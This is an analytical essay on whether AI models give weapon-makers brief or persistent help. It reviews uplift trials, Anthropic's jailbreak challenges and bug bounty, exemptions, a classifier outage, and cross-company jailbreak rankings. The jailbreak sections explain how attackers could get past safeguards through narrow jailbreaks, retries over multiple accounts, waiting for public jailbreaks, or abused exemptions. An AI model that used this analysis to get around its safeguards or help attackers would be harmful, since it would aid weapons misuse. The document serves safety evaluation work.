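Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons take little account of how much help an actor gets. According to thezvi's report on the August document, Anthropic puts the chance that a given actor attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates that thezvi quotes are 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such actors would give.

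thezvi thinks that several of these figures are too low and asks whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much AI helps. It surely should, and so should the chance of an attempt, since a programme is more likely to try if it expects to succeed. But a year of assistance and one decisive answer could raise either figure by the same amount.

A programme can also put more effort into getting its one answer than a lone novice can. It can assign several people to attack the safeguards for weeks, have its own scientists check the AI's answers, and stop as soon as it has what it needs.

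## What trials with human participants say about the guidance needed

Researchers can measure uplift directly by setting two groups the same hypothetical or harmless task, giving one group a model and the other only the internet, and comparing the results. These trials are better evidence than expert judgement, but only for the length of access participants had. A trial that gives participants a model for two days measures something close to brief guidance, and it would have to run for weeks to measure persistent guidance.

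### Plans written in a day or two

The earliest trials asked participants for written plans and found little uplift. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an OpenAI evaluation of 100 participants found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy from GPT-4, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the RAND exercise had only 15 teams and used models from summer 2023. The exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded from the evidence then available that information from public models did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack above what the internet already allowed.

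The difference was larger in Anthropic's trial. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25%. Participants using Claude models without safeguards scored 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. The Opus 4 score was 2.53 times the control score, and Anthropic had set its threshold for ASL-3 at 2.8 times. The margin of error on the 63% is 13 points either way, or roughly two to three times the control score, so the trial could not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

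These scores are marks on a rubric, so we can't read them as chances of success. All the participants in the Opus 4 trial had critical failures in their plans, and one fatal mistake makes a plan fail whether it scores 63% or 25%. A novice who lost access to the model after two days would be left with the mistake, so the result suggests that brief guidance from Opus 4 would not have been enough. A novice who kept access might discover the mistake in the laboratory and ask the model how to fix it, but the trial ended too early to show whether that would work. The result is therefore consistent with the assumption that novices need to return to the model for help, but the trial didn't test that assumption.

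Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to infer from such tests how much Claude would help with a complex project lasting months. Two days is still enough time for dozens of queries. The critical failures may also be out of date. As of February 2026, Anthropic had not repeated the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, because it reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, for which it has to decide whether lighter safeguards are enough.

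Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning trial for Amazon, with 527 participants who had at most some undergraduate training in the relevant science. One group used a pre-release model from the start, and another had only the internet. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model.

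The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, but neither domain showed material uplift, which can happen when people get nearly as far with a search engine.

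Anthropic decided to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons because access to materials limits radiological ones. The radiological result is compatible with that decision. Someone writing a plan doesn't have to obtain the materials, so a model could improve radiological plans a good deal without making an attack much more likely.

Amazon's rule is poorly suited to brief guidance. A novice who wants a plan from one session needs the model to be good at writing new plans and may never ask it to revise one. Under the rule, a model that greatly improved new plans but not revised ones would not count as giving material uplift. This could matter in practice, since Gupta and colleagues found significant effects in opposite directions on new and revised plans in at least one domain. The revision result is also hard to interpret because no group revised its plans without the model, so some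 of any improvement may have come from a second day's work.

### Hours of questions at a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments questions and coding tasks from eight biosecurity benchmarks. Those with models could use several from 2025. Participants had up to 1.5 hours for the shortest tasks and 13 hours for the longest.

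The 4.16 is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of accuracies exaggerates the change. Accuracy rose roughly three-and-a-half-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is still a large effect, and on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes, which gives a rough measure of how the benefit changed over time. On most benchmarks, scores rose over time for participants with models and stayed largely flat for those without. This is some evidence that continued use helps, at least over a few hours. But participants were not assigned to shorter or longer access, and they could stop when they felt they were making no progress. They also had no experiments to run between questions, so the trial didn't test how much a novice gains by returning to the model with a failed result.

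Another comparison in the same study favours brief guidance. The best model working alone often did better than the novices who had hours to question several models. On a test of molecular biology, for instance, the model alone scored 0.49 and the assisted novices 0.25. On the multiple-choice benchmarks the models answered without any follow-up, so a novice could often have done better by copying one answer than by discussing it. (On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader test of difficult questions, the assisted novices did better than any model alone.)

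Experts had already written those questions, but a novice in a laboratory has to work out what has gone wrong and describe it before a model can give him a useful answer. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly notes that models can troubleshoot specific problems "for people who know what to ask for". Much of the back-and-forth a novice needs may go into finding the right question. If so, better models could shorten it by asking him for the details he has left out.

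The models gave no measurable advantage on the longest task, a virology design problem that took up to 13 hours. Participants scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models didn't help because both groups were given the key scientific paper, though the instructions also omitted a required section by mistake. If they are right about the paper, models usually help novices partly by finding the right source. That takes one good answer, and a novice can keep using the source after losing access to the model.

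### Weeks in a laboratory

Laboratory trials are rarer because they are slow and expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a task that took about three days. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in four.

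The pilot is even less informative about persistent guidance, because a human expert offered to help anyone who got stuck. An attacker working alone would have to rely on the model when stuck.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on sustained use. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the models had no safety classifiers.

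Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the 37 sessions a typical participant attended. This is persistent guidance, and far more than the dozens of prompts Anthropic assumes in its threat model.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few successes, the trial could not rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the internet-only group's actual rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

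Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval extends below 1, so the models may not have helped, but the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

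A modest gain at each task may matter more to someone who gets it repeatedly. If a model made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent stages, a person who used it throughout would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three, while a person it helped at only one stage would be 1.4 times as likely. This is a reasonable argument for worrying more about persistent guidance, but the trial doesn't confirm it, since the model group did no better on the full sequence.

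The trial also gives a rough upper limit on how much brief guidance helps. Participants with eight weeks of access could have asked for a complete plan on the first day and then ignored the model. So unless continued access hurts performance, a single day with the same models should not help a similar group more than eight weeks would. If the upper end of the interval is about right, brief help from those models would probably not have made novices more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. This limit applies only to novices and to models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

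On the cell culture task, in which participants had to keep cells alive and growing, those who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed. Persistence may still help. Participants chose how much to ask, and those who struggled may have asked more, which would hide a real benefit. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a fairly large benefit.

### The missing comparison

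No public trial appears to have randomly varied the number of queries or the length of access. The five more recent trials differ widely in how long people had access to a model, but they also differ in the task, the models and the participants, so we can't isolate the effect of time by comparing them.

| Trial | Time with a model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two days | A written plan |
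| Gupta and colleagues | One day, to write a plan or revise one | A written plan |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Answers and code |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | About three days per attempt | Laboratory work |
| Hong and colleagues | 39 sessions over eight weeks | Laboratory work |

Amazon's trial comes closest, because it varied when the help arrived. But everyone who had the model had it for one day.

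A trial to test the assumption would need at least three groups: one with no model, one with a model for the first day only and one with a model throughout. All three would do the same laboratory work for several weeks. If the first-day group did nearly as well as the group with continuous access, Anthropic's reason for ranking persistent guidance so far above brief guidance would be much weaker. Researchers could also limit the number of queries, to separate the effect of how many questions people ask from the effect of how long they can keep asking.

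Cost is probably one reason why nobody has published such a trial. If 60% of people succeeded at a task with first-day access and 70% with continuous access, a trial would need about 350 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That is more than twice as many people per group as Hong and colleagues had in total. Measuring progress through the steps instead of final success might reduce the number. A small trial would still be worth running, since it could detect a very large gap and no direct comparison has yet tested the assumption.

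### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Without that comparison, estimates of the guidance needed depend heavily on how much tacit knowledge a weapon requires, meaning skill that instructions do not convey. The more it requires, the less useful a plan is without later advice on what went wrong.

Brent and McKelvey think that safety assessments overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. Besides the case of the Norwegian bomb-maker, they draw on past efforts to document how to produce viruses, and they identify elements of success in technical projects that a model can describe in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. But their dialogues are stronger evidence of what the models can explain than of what a novice could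 do with the explanation, or of whether he would have asked the right questions.

Romero-Severson and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. While designing their pilot, they found that an earlier version of ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, advice an experienced technician would have ignored.

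The results from Hong and colleagues offer some support to both sides. The researchers expected cell culture to be difficult for novices, because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet-only group succeeded, as did 69% of the group with models. This supports Brent and McKelvey, because it suggests that people can learn some supposedly tacit skills from public material and practice. It also limits how much of the success can be attributed to the AI. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and a novice who can learn a skill from a free video doesn't need to jailbreak a model to learn it.

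Participants were held back by the models' mistakes as well as by a lack of manual skill. On molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. These are errors of knowledge and reasoning, so better models should make fewer of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments. Because the low completion rates of 2025 may partly reflect the models' mistakes, we should be careful about treating them as proof that the need for laboratory skill will keep novices out.

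Part of the dispute arises because people use "tacit knowledge" for two kinds of knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which tests models on hazardous knowledge, counts the ability to troubleshoot experiments as tacit knowledge and tests it with written questions. An expert could put much of that knowledge into words, even if nobody has published it. The term also covers manual skill and the ability to judge by eye, which come mainly from practice.

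A model is best placed to supply knowledge that an expert could put into words. A novice can get that knowledge in one session only if he or the model can foresee the problem. Some skills come only with practice, and for those neither a plan nor three months of daily access to a chatbot is enough. The chatbot can help him interpret a failed attempt, but he still has to make the next one himself. A project that takes months of practice therefore doesn't necessarily take months of advice. The need for tacit knowledge is a good argument against the one-session plan, but it supports persistent guidance less than it first seems to.

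The dispute matters much less for a trained person who lacks one step, since he already has most of the practical skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask targeted questions and recognise wrong answers, which may be why models have helped trained researchers more than the novices in the trial. All five trials in the table gave models to novices, so the case in which brief guidance seems most dangerous, that of the trained person, is almost untested.

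## Which jailbreaks matter under each threat model

A trained chemist who lacks one answer and a novice with months of work ahead face the same safeguards but need different kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic concentrates on universal, capability-preserving jailbreaks because the novice would need one. The chemist can use any jailbreak that works once on his question and gives him an answer he can recognise as correct, so many more jailbreaks matter in his case.

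### Universality, quality and duration

The more answers an attacker needs, the more universal the jailbreak has to be. If it works on a given share of the questions in a domain, and its success on each question is independent of the others, the attacker's chance of getting all of them is that share raised to the power of the number of answers needed.

| Share of questions the jailbreak works on | Chance of getting 1 answer | Chance of getting all 8 | Chance of getting all 24 |
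|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% | Practically none |
| 90% | 90% | 43% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% | 79% |

Raising a jailbreak's success rate from 90% to 99% barely helps the chemist, but it makes the novice with two dozen questions about ten times as likely to get everything he needs. The table understates the novice's chances, because he could look up some of the missing answers or try a second jailbreak on them. It also uses the same success rate for every question, although Anthropic found that some are easier to jailbreak than others. A novice with many questions will probably have some hard ones. The chemist has only one question, which may be much easier or harder than average, so a success rate averaged over many questions is a poor guide to his chances.

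A jailbreak that makes the model less accurate also does more damage to a long plan than to a single answer. On the forty-step plan considered earlier, lowering accuracy from 99% to 95% per step would cut the chance of a fully correct plan from 67% to 13%. Someone with a single question would see his chance of a correct answer fall by four percentage points. His training may help him catch an error, but it would not help him fill in the detail he was missing if the jailbreak strips it from the answer.

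Anthropic doesn't list duration as a separate property, but its argument depends on duration. It worries less about short-lived jailbreaks because it thinks they are of little use in a long project. A novice could use a series of short-lived jailbreaks instead of one lasting one if he kept finding them, while the chemist needs a jailbreak that lasts for one conversation.

Universality is a matter of degree, and Anthropic has used different thresholds for it. The summary of its 2025 report defines a highly effective universal jailbreak as one that works for the majority of questions in a domain, while its public challenge required answers to all eight questions. A jailbreak that works on 40% of questions meets neither standard, but it would give someone with only one question a 40% chance of getting an answer.

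Anthropic's claims about its newer models leave the same gap. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which deals mainly with cybersecurity, repeats that claim but predicts that people will find some narrow jailbreaks that unlock specific harmful behaviour. Both can be true, but the prediction about narrow jailbreaks matters more to anyone worried about brief guidance.

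### The eight-question challenge

In its public challenge, Anthropic asked red-teamers to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an early version of its classifiers. A grader scored each answer against a rubric, and participants could use the scores to improve their attempts. On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers. Only four of them got answers to all eight questions. Each of the four worked for at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50 hours.

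For someone worried about persistent guidance, this is strong evidence that the classifiers work. Almost 99% of the people who beat them once did not do so eight times, and a weapon-maker would need dozens of answers. The work also did not become trivial once a red-teamer had a method. Even those who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. At that rate, a novice with 24 questions would need another 48 hours or more after the first eight.

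Fifty hours, however, is little more than a working week, so the time alone would not do much to deter someone planning months of laboratory work. The result is reassuring mainly because so few people finished, which suggests that the task required unusual skill.

Someone worried about brief guidance will look at the 339 people who each got past the safeguards on a question that Anthropic had chosen because the model should not answer it. The first question may have been unusually easy, and we don't know how many people tried it and failed, or how long it took those who succeeded. Without those figures, the challenge is weak evidence that the classifiers would stop a person who needs one answer, and the large number of people who succeeded once is a reason to doubt that they would.

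The challenge also measured how much the jailbreaks damaged the answers. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed earned on average between 59% and 75% of the marks a helpful-only model earned, and on the eighth they scored slightly higher than it did. Anthropic takes the lower marks as a sign that many jailbreaks make a model less capable, but it concedes that much of the gap probably arose because participants moved on as soon as they passed.

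The scores support that concession. On six of the eight questions, the average jailbroken answer was within 0.2 points of the pass mark. The comparison therefore reflects where Anthropic set the pass mark more than how good the answers could have become with more effort, and a person with only one question has no reason to stop at a passing answer.

Another reason the rubric suits the novice better than the chemist is that it gives marks for details that often recur in the helpful-only model's answers. The novice needs those details, but the chemist probably knows most of them already and is looking for something less common. A jailbroken answer's score may not reflect whether it contains that less common information.

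### How far the challenge generalises

Anthropic names three limits on this evidence. The first is that the classifiers it deployed in 2025 were smaller than the ones in the challenge and tuned to block fewer innocent requests, so they might have been easier to beat. But in an automated test on jailbreaks from an earlier bug bounty, the classifiers Anthropic was about to release blocked 98.3% of attempts, while an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack blocked 93.1%. Anthropic has since replaced the 2025 classifiers too, so the 33-hour figure describes a system that is no longer in use. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the system Anthropic introduced in early 2026 catches harmful prompts more reliably and costs much less to run.

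Another limit is that an attacker may find it easier to jailbreak a model on their own questions than on the eight in the challenge. Those eight were all about chemical weapons, while the classifiers Anthropic launched in May 2025 covered biological ones. The last limit is that red-teamers were new to classifier guards. They will adapt, and so will the people who build the guards.

The grader's feedback also matters, especially for a novice. On the sixth question, the successful red-teamers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. A novice at home has no grader and often can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so the challenge probably understates how long he would need. A trained chemist can do much of the grading himself.

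Participants may also have lost interest. Anthropic doesn't list this as a limitation, but it seems likely in a public contest, where anyone could leave after an amusing first success. If many of the 335 who didn't finish stopped for this reason, the share who could have finished is higher than 1%. A determined attacker would not lose interest so easily. Figures on how long the 335 kept trying would help separate those who failed from those who gave up.

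The same problem affects an earlier study in which Anthropic invited 405 red-teamers to attack a guarded model. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give on most of the questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours in total, which averages about seven and a half hours each, far less than the 33 hours that each of the four successful people in the later challenge needed. Some no doubt worked much longer than others, but the total makes a typical participant's effort sound more intense than it was.

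### Novices with a jailbroken model

A trial can test the quality of jailbroken answers more directly than a rubric, by giving people the answers and seeing what they produce. Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology up to 16 hours over two to three days to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak, so they didn't have to find one themselves. People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans.

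The group with the jailbroken model did no better than the internet-only group, within the limits of what the trial could detect. The group with the helpful-only model did significantly better than both. Anthropic concludes that this jailbreak severely weakened the model.

The comparison with the helpful-only model is more reliable, because with eight people in each group, only a large difference reaches significance. The lack of a difference from the internet-only group is weaker evidence, because a trial of this size would miss a real gain of one standard deviation, which is a large effect, more than half the time. The jailbroken model may therefore still have helped a fair amount.

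Anthropic also gave the group with the jailbroken model three days, while the others had two, because of technical problems at the start. If the extra day more than made up for the lost time, it should have raised that group's scores, which makes the poor result more convincing. But losing more than a day to the problems could have lowered the scores. Anthropic confirmed that participants could get relevant answers from the tool, which makes a purely technical explanation less likely.

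Under the persistent-guidance threat model, the trial is encouraging, because a jailbreak that doesn't help novices write a better plan in three days is unlikely to help them complete two months of laboratory work. The trial is also some evidence about brief guidance, since it tested whether novices can write a good plan with a short period of access, and with this jailbreak they apparently can't. But it provides almost no evidence about trained people, because answers too patchy for a novice to build a plan on may still contain the one correct detail a trained person lacks.

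Anthropic warns that the result "should not be assumed to apply to all jailbreaks". Most of the other jailbreaks its red-teamers found before the May 2025 release also gave much worse answers than an unguarded model, though by varying amounts. In February 2026, Anthropic still described the testing behind its general claim that jailbreaks degrade answers as limited. This matters more under the brief-guidance threat model, because Anthropic relies partly on degradation to argue that its safeguards would reduce the risk even if short interactions turned out to be enough.

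### Routes to an unguarded answer

In both reports, Anthropic lists the ways someone might obtain persistent guidance. Most of these would also work for someone who needs very little help, often more easily.

| Route | Someone who needs months of help | Someone who needs one answer |
|---|---|---|
| A publicly known jailbreak | Needs a universal one that lasts, or a steady supply | Needs one that works on his question before it is repaired |
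| A jailbreak he finds himself | Has to find a universal one and keep it working | Can stop at the first narrow one that works |
| A jailbreak he buys | Needs the seller and other buyers to keep it secret | Needs it to work once |
| An abused exemption from the classifiers | Has to go unnoticed for months | Can finish in one visit |
| Stolen model weights | Gets everything he needs | Gets far more than he needs |

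Anthropic considers the public jailbreak the most important route, and defines "publicly known" as something a person could find with a simple internet search. As of February 2026, Anthropic had not learned of any public universal jailbreak for its classifiers since launching them in May 2025. Its threat intelligence work had also found none for sale or in private circulation, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether none existed or its contractors had failed to get into the places where people might share them. Both findings cover only universal jailbreaks, so a narrow one could still exist on a public forum, and that might be all the chemist needs.

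In its 2025 report, Anthropic called it unlikely that an attacker would privately find a universal jailbreak. The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and others did, because Anthropic can start repairs once it knows about a jailbreak. In its 2026 report, Anthropic called private discovery plausible but noted that extensive red-teaming had found few universal jailbreaks. Many of those exploited overlapping weaknesses, so repairing the known ones may also close some that nobody has reported. The argument about overlapping weaknesses applies to brief guidance better than the argument about timing. Repairs can also close narrow jailbreaks, but an attacker who needs only one answer doesn't have to stay ahead of the bounty hunters for long.

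Anthropic's case against the black market changes in the same way. A buyer needs a jailbreak that exists well before others find it and a seller who deals only with people who won't report it for a bounty. He also has to accept the risk that the purchase will expose him. The first two conditions keep the jailbreak working for a long time, so they matter much less to someone who will use it once, but he still risks exposure.

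An exemption gives an attacker the unguarded model without a jailbreak, so the answers lose no quality. Anthropic grants exemptions to vetted users whose legitimate work the classifiers would block. As of February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had one. Anthropic also doesn't require classifiers in its service for people with US security clearances on secret government networks. It thinks abuse is unlikely but "not implausible", and expects to grant more exemptions over time. Since November 2025, it has granted them to individual employees of large organisations instead of whole organisations, which reduces the number of people who could misuse one.

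Anthropic also watches for leaked access keys and monitors how trusted customers use the model. This gives it more time to catch a novice who keeps coming back than someone who visits once. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that, in an April 2026 incident, contractors at a data-labelling firm obtained a key that let them use the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview outside their assigned work for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside report. Two weeks would be more than enough time for someone with one question, but a novice's project would take longer.

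Stealing the model's weights is the one route that hardly suits someone who needs only brief guidance, because few people would attempt such a difficult theft for one answer. Anthropic believes its security would make theft hard for most attackers, but excludes sophisticated insiders and those with state backing from that claim. It separately lists the possibility that a thief makes a version without safeguards widely available. Anyone could then ask one question or many, so it would no longer matter which threat model was right. Anthropic considers such a release unlikely, partly because it expects to notice one and act to shut it down.

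Both lists end with harmless-looking questions that add up to real help, a route that also requires no jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak that works once isn't among the seven routes in the 2025 report or the seven that Anthropic left unredacted in 2026. The lists leave it out because they cover ways to get persistent guidance, which such a jailbreak can't provide.

### Paying for jailbreaks and rating them

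Anthropic's bug bounty also reflects the assumption that attackers need persistent guidance. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, paying more for the more universal and higher-quality ones. It calculated that the top payment would come to $520 an hour for a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours. By February 2026 Anthropic had raised the maximum to $45,000 and was also paying for non-universal jailbreaks, partly to encourage participation. On average, more than 100 people a month were trying.

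Paying most for universal jailbreaks makes sense if they are the main danger, but it also affects what Anthropic learns, because a red-teamer who finds a narrow weakness has a financial reason to keep working on it until it covers more questions. Smaller payments for narrower jailbreaks partly offset this, as does Anthropic's ability to watch the attempts made through the programme and train its classifiers on them.

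Anthropic has proposed a more explicit way of ranking cybersecurity jailbreaks, after a dispute over one that was not universal. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

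Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to compare the jailbroken model with what other models could do. It also argued that the industry needed a common standard, because without one developers and governments could not agree on which jailbreaks were urgent.

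The draft standard, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores.

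The second score, which Anthropic calls breadth, measures how universal a jailbreak is. A jailbreak that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero. Anthropic cares about breadth because a broad jailbreak lets an attacker hit many targets or repeat an attack at scale, and because it is more likely to cover every step of an attack that requires several. The second reason applies directly to the novice who wants to make a biological weapon. The first is weaker in that case, because an attacker who releases a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic doesn't need to repeat the attack.

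The draft compares a jailbroken model with the tools available on the day of the assessment, whereas Anthropic's 2025 report on weapons uses a fixed 2023 baseline. Anthropic gives the example of a famous software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before anyone else could, would be serious, but one that let a model find it today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

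If we applied the cyber scale to weapons, it would probably underrate the jailbreak the chemist needs. That jailbreak might take a specialist months to develop, work on only one question and take great skill to use, but supply a step that even experts can't find. It would get the top score for going beyond existing tools and little or nothing on the other criteria. A jailbreak that anyone could find and use, and that gave novices modest help on many questions, might well get a higher total.

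Anthropic partly allows for this. The total sets only a minimum, and reviewers can raise the rating if a specific output is severe enough to require a response on its own, even when the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. Anthropic's example is a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. This exception is easier to apply to software than to weapons, because reviewers can test a vulnerability and count the computers it affects. To recognize that one answer about a weapon is critical, they would have to know which step the attacker is missing.

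## Which safeguards are sufficient under each threat model

No safeguard stops every attempt, so how good it has to be depends on how many times an attacker must get past it. Three calculations show roughly how much this matters. They use simple, illustrative numbers, and nobody knows the real probabilities.

### One answer or thirty

If a safeguard lets through nine questions in ten, and each outcome is independent of the others, someone who needs thirty answers will get all of them only about 4% of the time. Even a weak safeguard could therefore stop a long project, as long as a single refusal is enough to ruin it.

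A universal jailbreak removes this protection. Suppose that nine attackers in ten have a jailbreak that works on every question and the tenth has nothing. An average question still gets an answer 90% of the time, but someone who needs thirty answers now gets all of them 90% of the time. The safeguard protected against that person only because it failed at random on different questions. An average block rate therefore doesn't show whether the failures come from a few techniques that work on everything, which is what we most need to know about persistent guidance. Anthropic's eight-question challenge is some evidence on this, since most people who got one answer never got the rest.

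Retrying weakens the protection too. If an attacker can ask each question twice, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, his chance of getting all thirty answers rises from 4% to 74%. With three attempts it is 97%. So the need for many answers protects us only if the attacker loses something when an attempt fails, such as his account.

With better safeguards, the penalty for a failed attempt matters even more. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the trained person needs about 100 attempts on average and the novice about 3,000. If a company banned each account after twenty blocked attempts, the novice would need about 150 accounts. The trained person would have an 18% chance of getting his answer with one account and a 63% chance with five.

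Opening five accounts is probably not hard for a determined professional. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the people in five biological case studies that Anthropic published in September 2026 had bypassed the controls that block users in certain regions.

### Waiting for a jailbreak

At the upper end of Anthropic's 2025 forecast, public universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, so a 60-day project would include between 6 and 12 such days. If those days fall at random, someone who can wait 30 days has a 96% chance of getting at least one when they make up one day in ten, and about a 99.9% chance when they make up one in five.

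So even if the forecast is right, it offers little protection against a patient person with one question. The novice can also save up his questions, except those that depend on his earlier results, and they probably come in batches. If he has to act on one batch of answers before writing the next batch of questions, he waits an average of nine days for each batch. Four batches would extend his 60-day project to 96 days, and twenty would extend it to eight months.

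If a weapon-maker had sixty questions, having to ask them in four batches would be a nuisance, while having to ask them in twenty might make him give up. We can't tell which case is more realistic from Anthropic's description of persistent guidance as dozens of queries over weeks.

Real open days are also likely to come in runs, because a public jailbreak works until the developer blocks it. Suppose one appears every 50 days and lasts five. The share of open days is still one in ten, but someone who waits 30 days has only a 68% chance of getting an open day. The novice may prefer runs, since he can ask a question, try something in the laboratory and ask again before the jailbreak is blocked. Two safeguards with the same share of open days can therefore give different protection.

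### The forecast after nine months

Anthropic reviewed the forecast in February 2026, when it still knew of no public universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks appeared at random once every 50 days on average, even a six-month gap would occur only about 3% of the time. The forecast allowed for the possibility that a jailbreak would be available on fewer than one day in ten, so the record doesn't contradict it, but public universal jailbreaks seem to have been rarer than Anthropic feared.

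However, the review found that jailbreaks Anthropic learned of privately, through its bug bounty or outside red-teamers, took longer to repair than it had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one. These don't count towards the forecast because they weren't public, but someone else could have found and used the same weakness before Anthropic repaired it. Anthropic didn't publish the number of these jailbreaks or the repair times, so we can't calculate how many days Claude was vulnerable to them.

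The forecast also leaves out failures that don't involve a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would treat a classifier outage that let harmful queries through as somewhat like a period with a universal jailbreak, but worse. It expected outages to be rare. The Next Web reports that biological classifiers were later found to have been off for eleven months on systems used by contractors. Counting public jailbreaks would not reveal this gap.

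### Models from other companies

An attacker who can't get past Claude's safeguards can try another company's model. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a ranking of the safeguards on four leading models (press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

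FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for those models would cost more than $14,200. It calls its standard a minimum because the search used basic, published techniques.

A novice who could use either of the two weaker systems may be able to get help on almost any day. This seems to matter more for persistent guidance than for brief guidance. A novice needs an adviser with broad knowledge and patience, and several models may be good enough for that. But only the most capable model may be able to supply the step a trained person is missing, in which case weak safeguards on other models don't help him.

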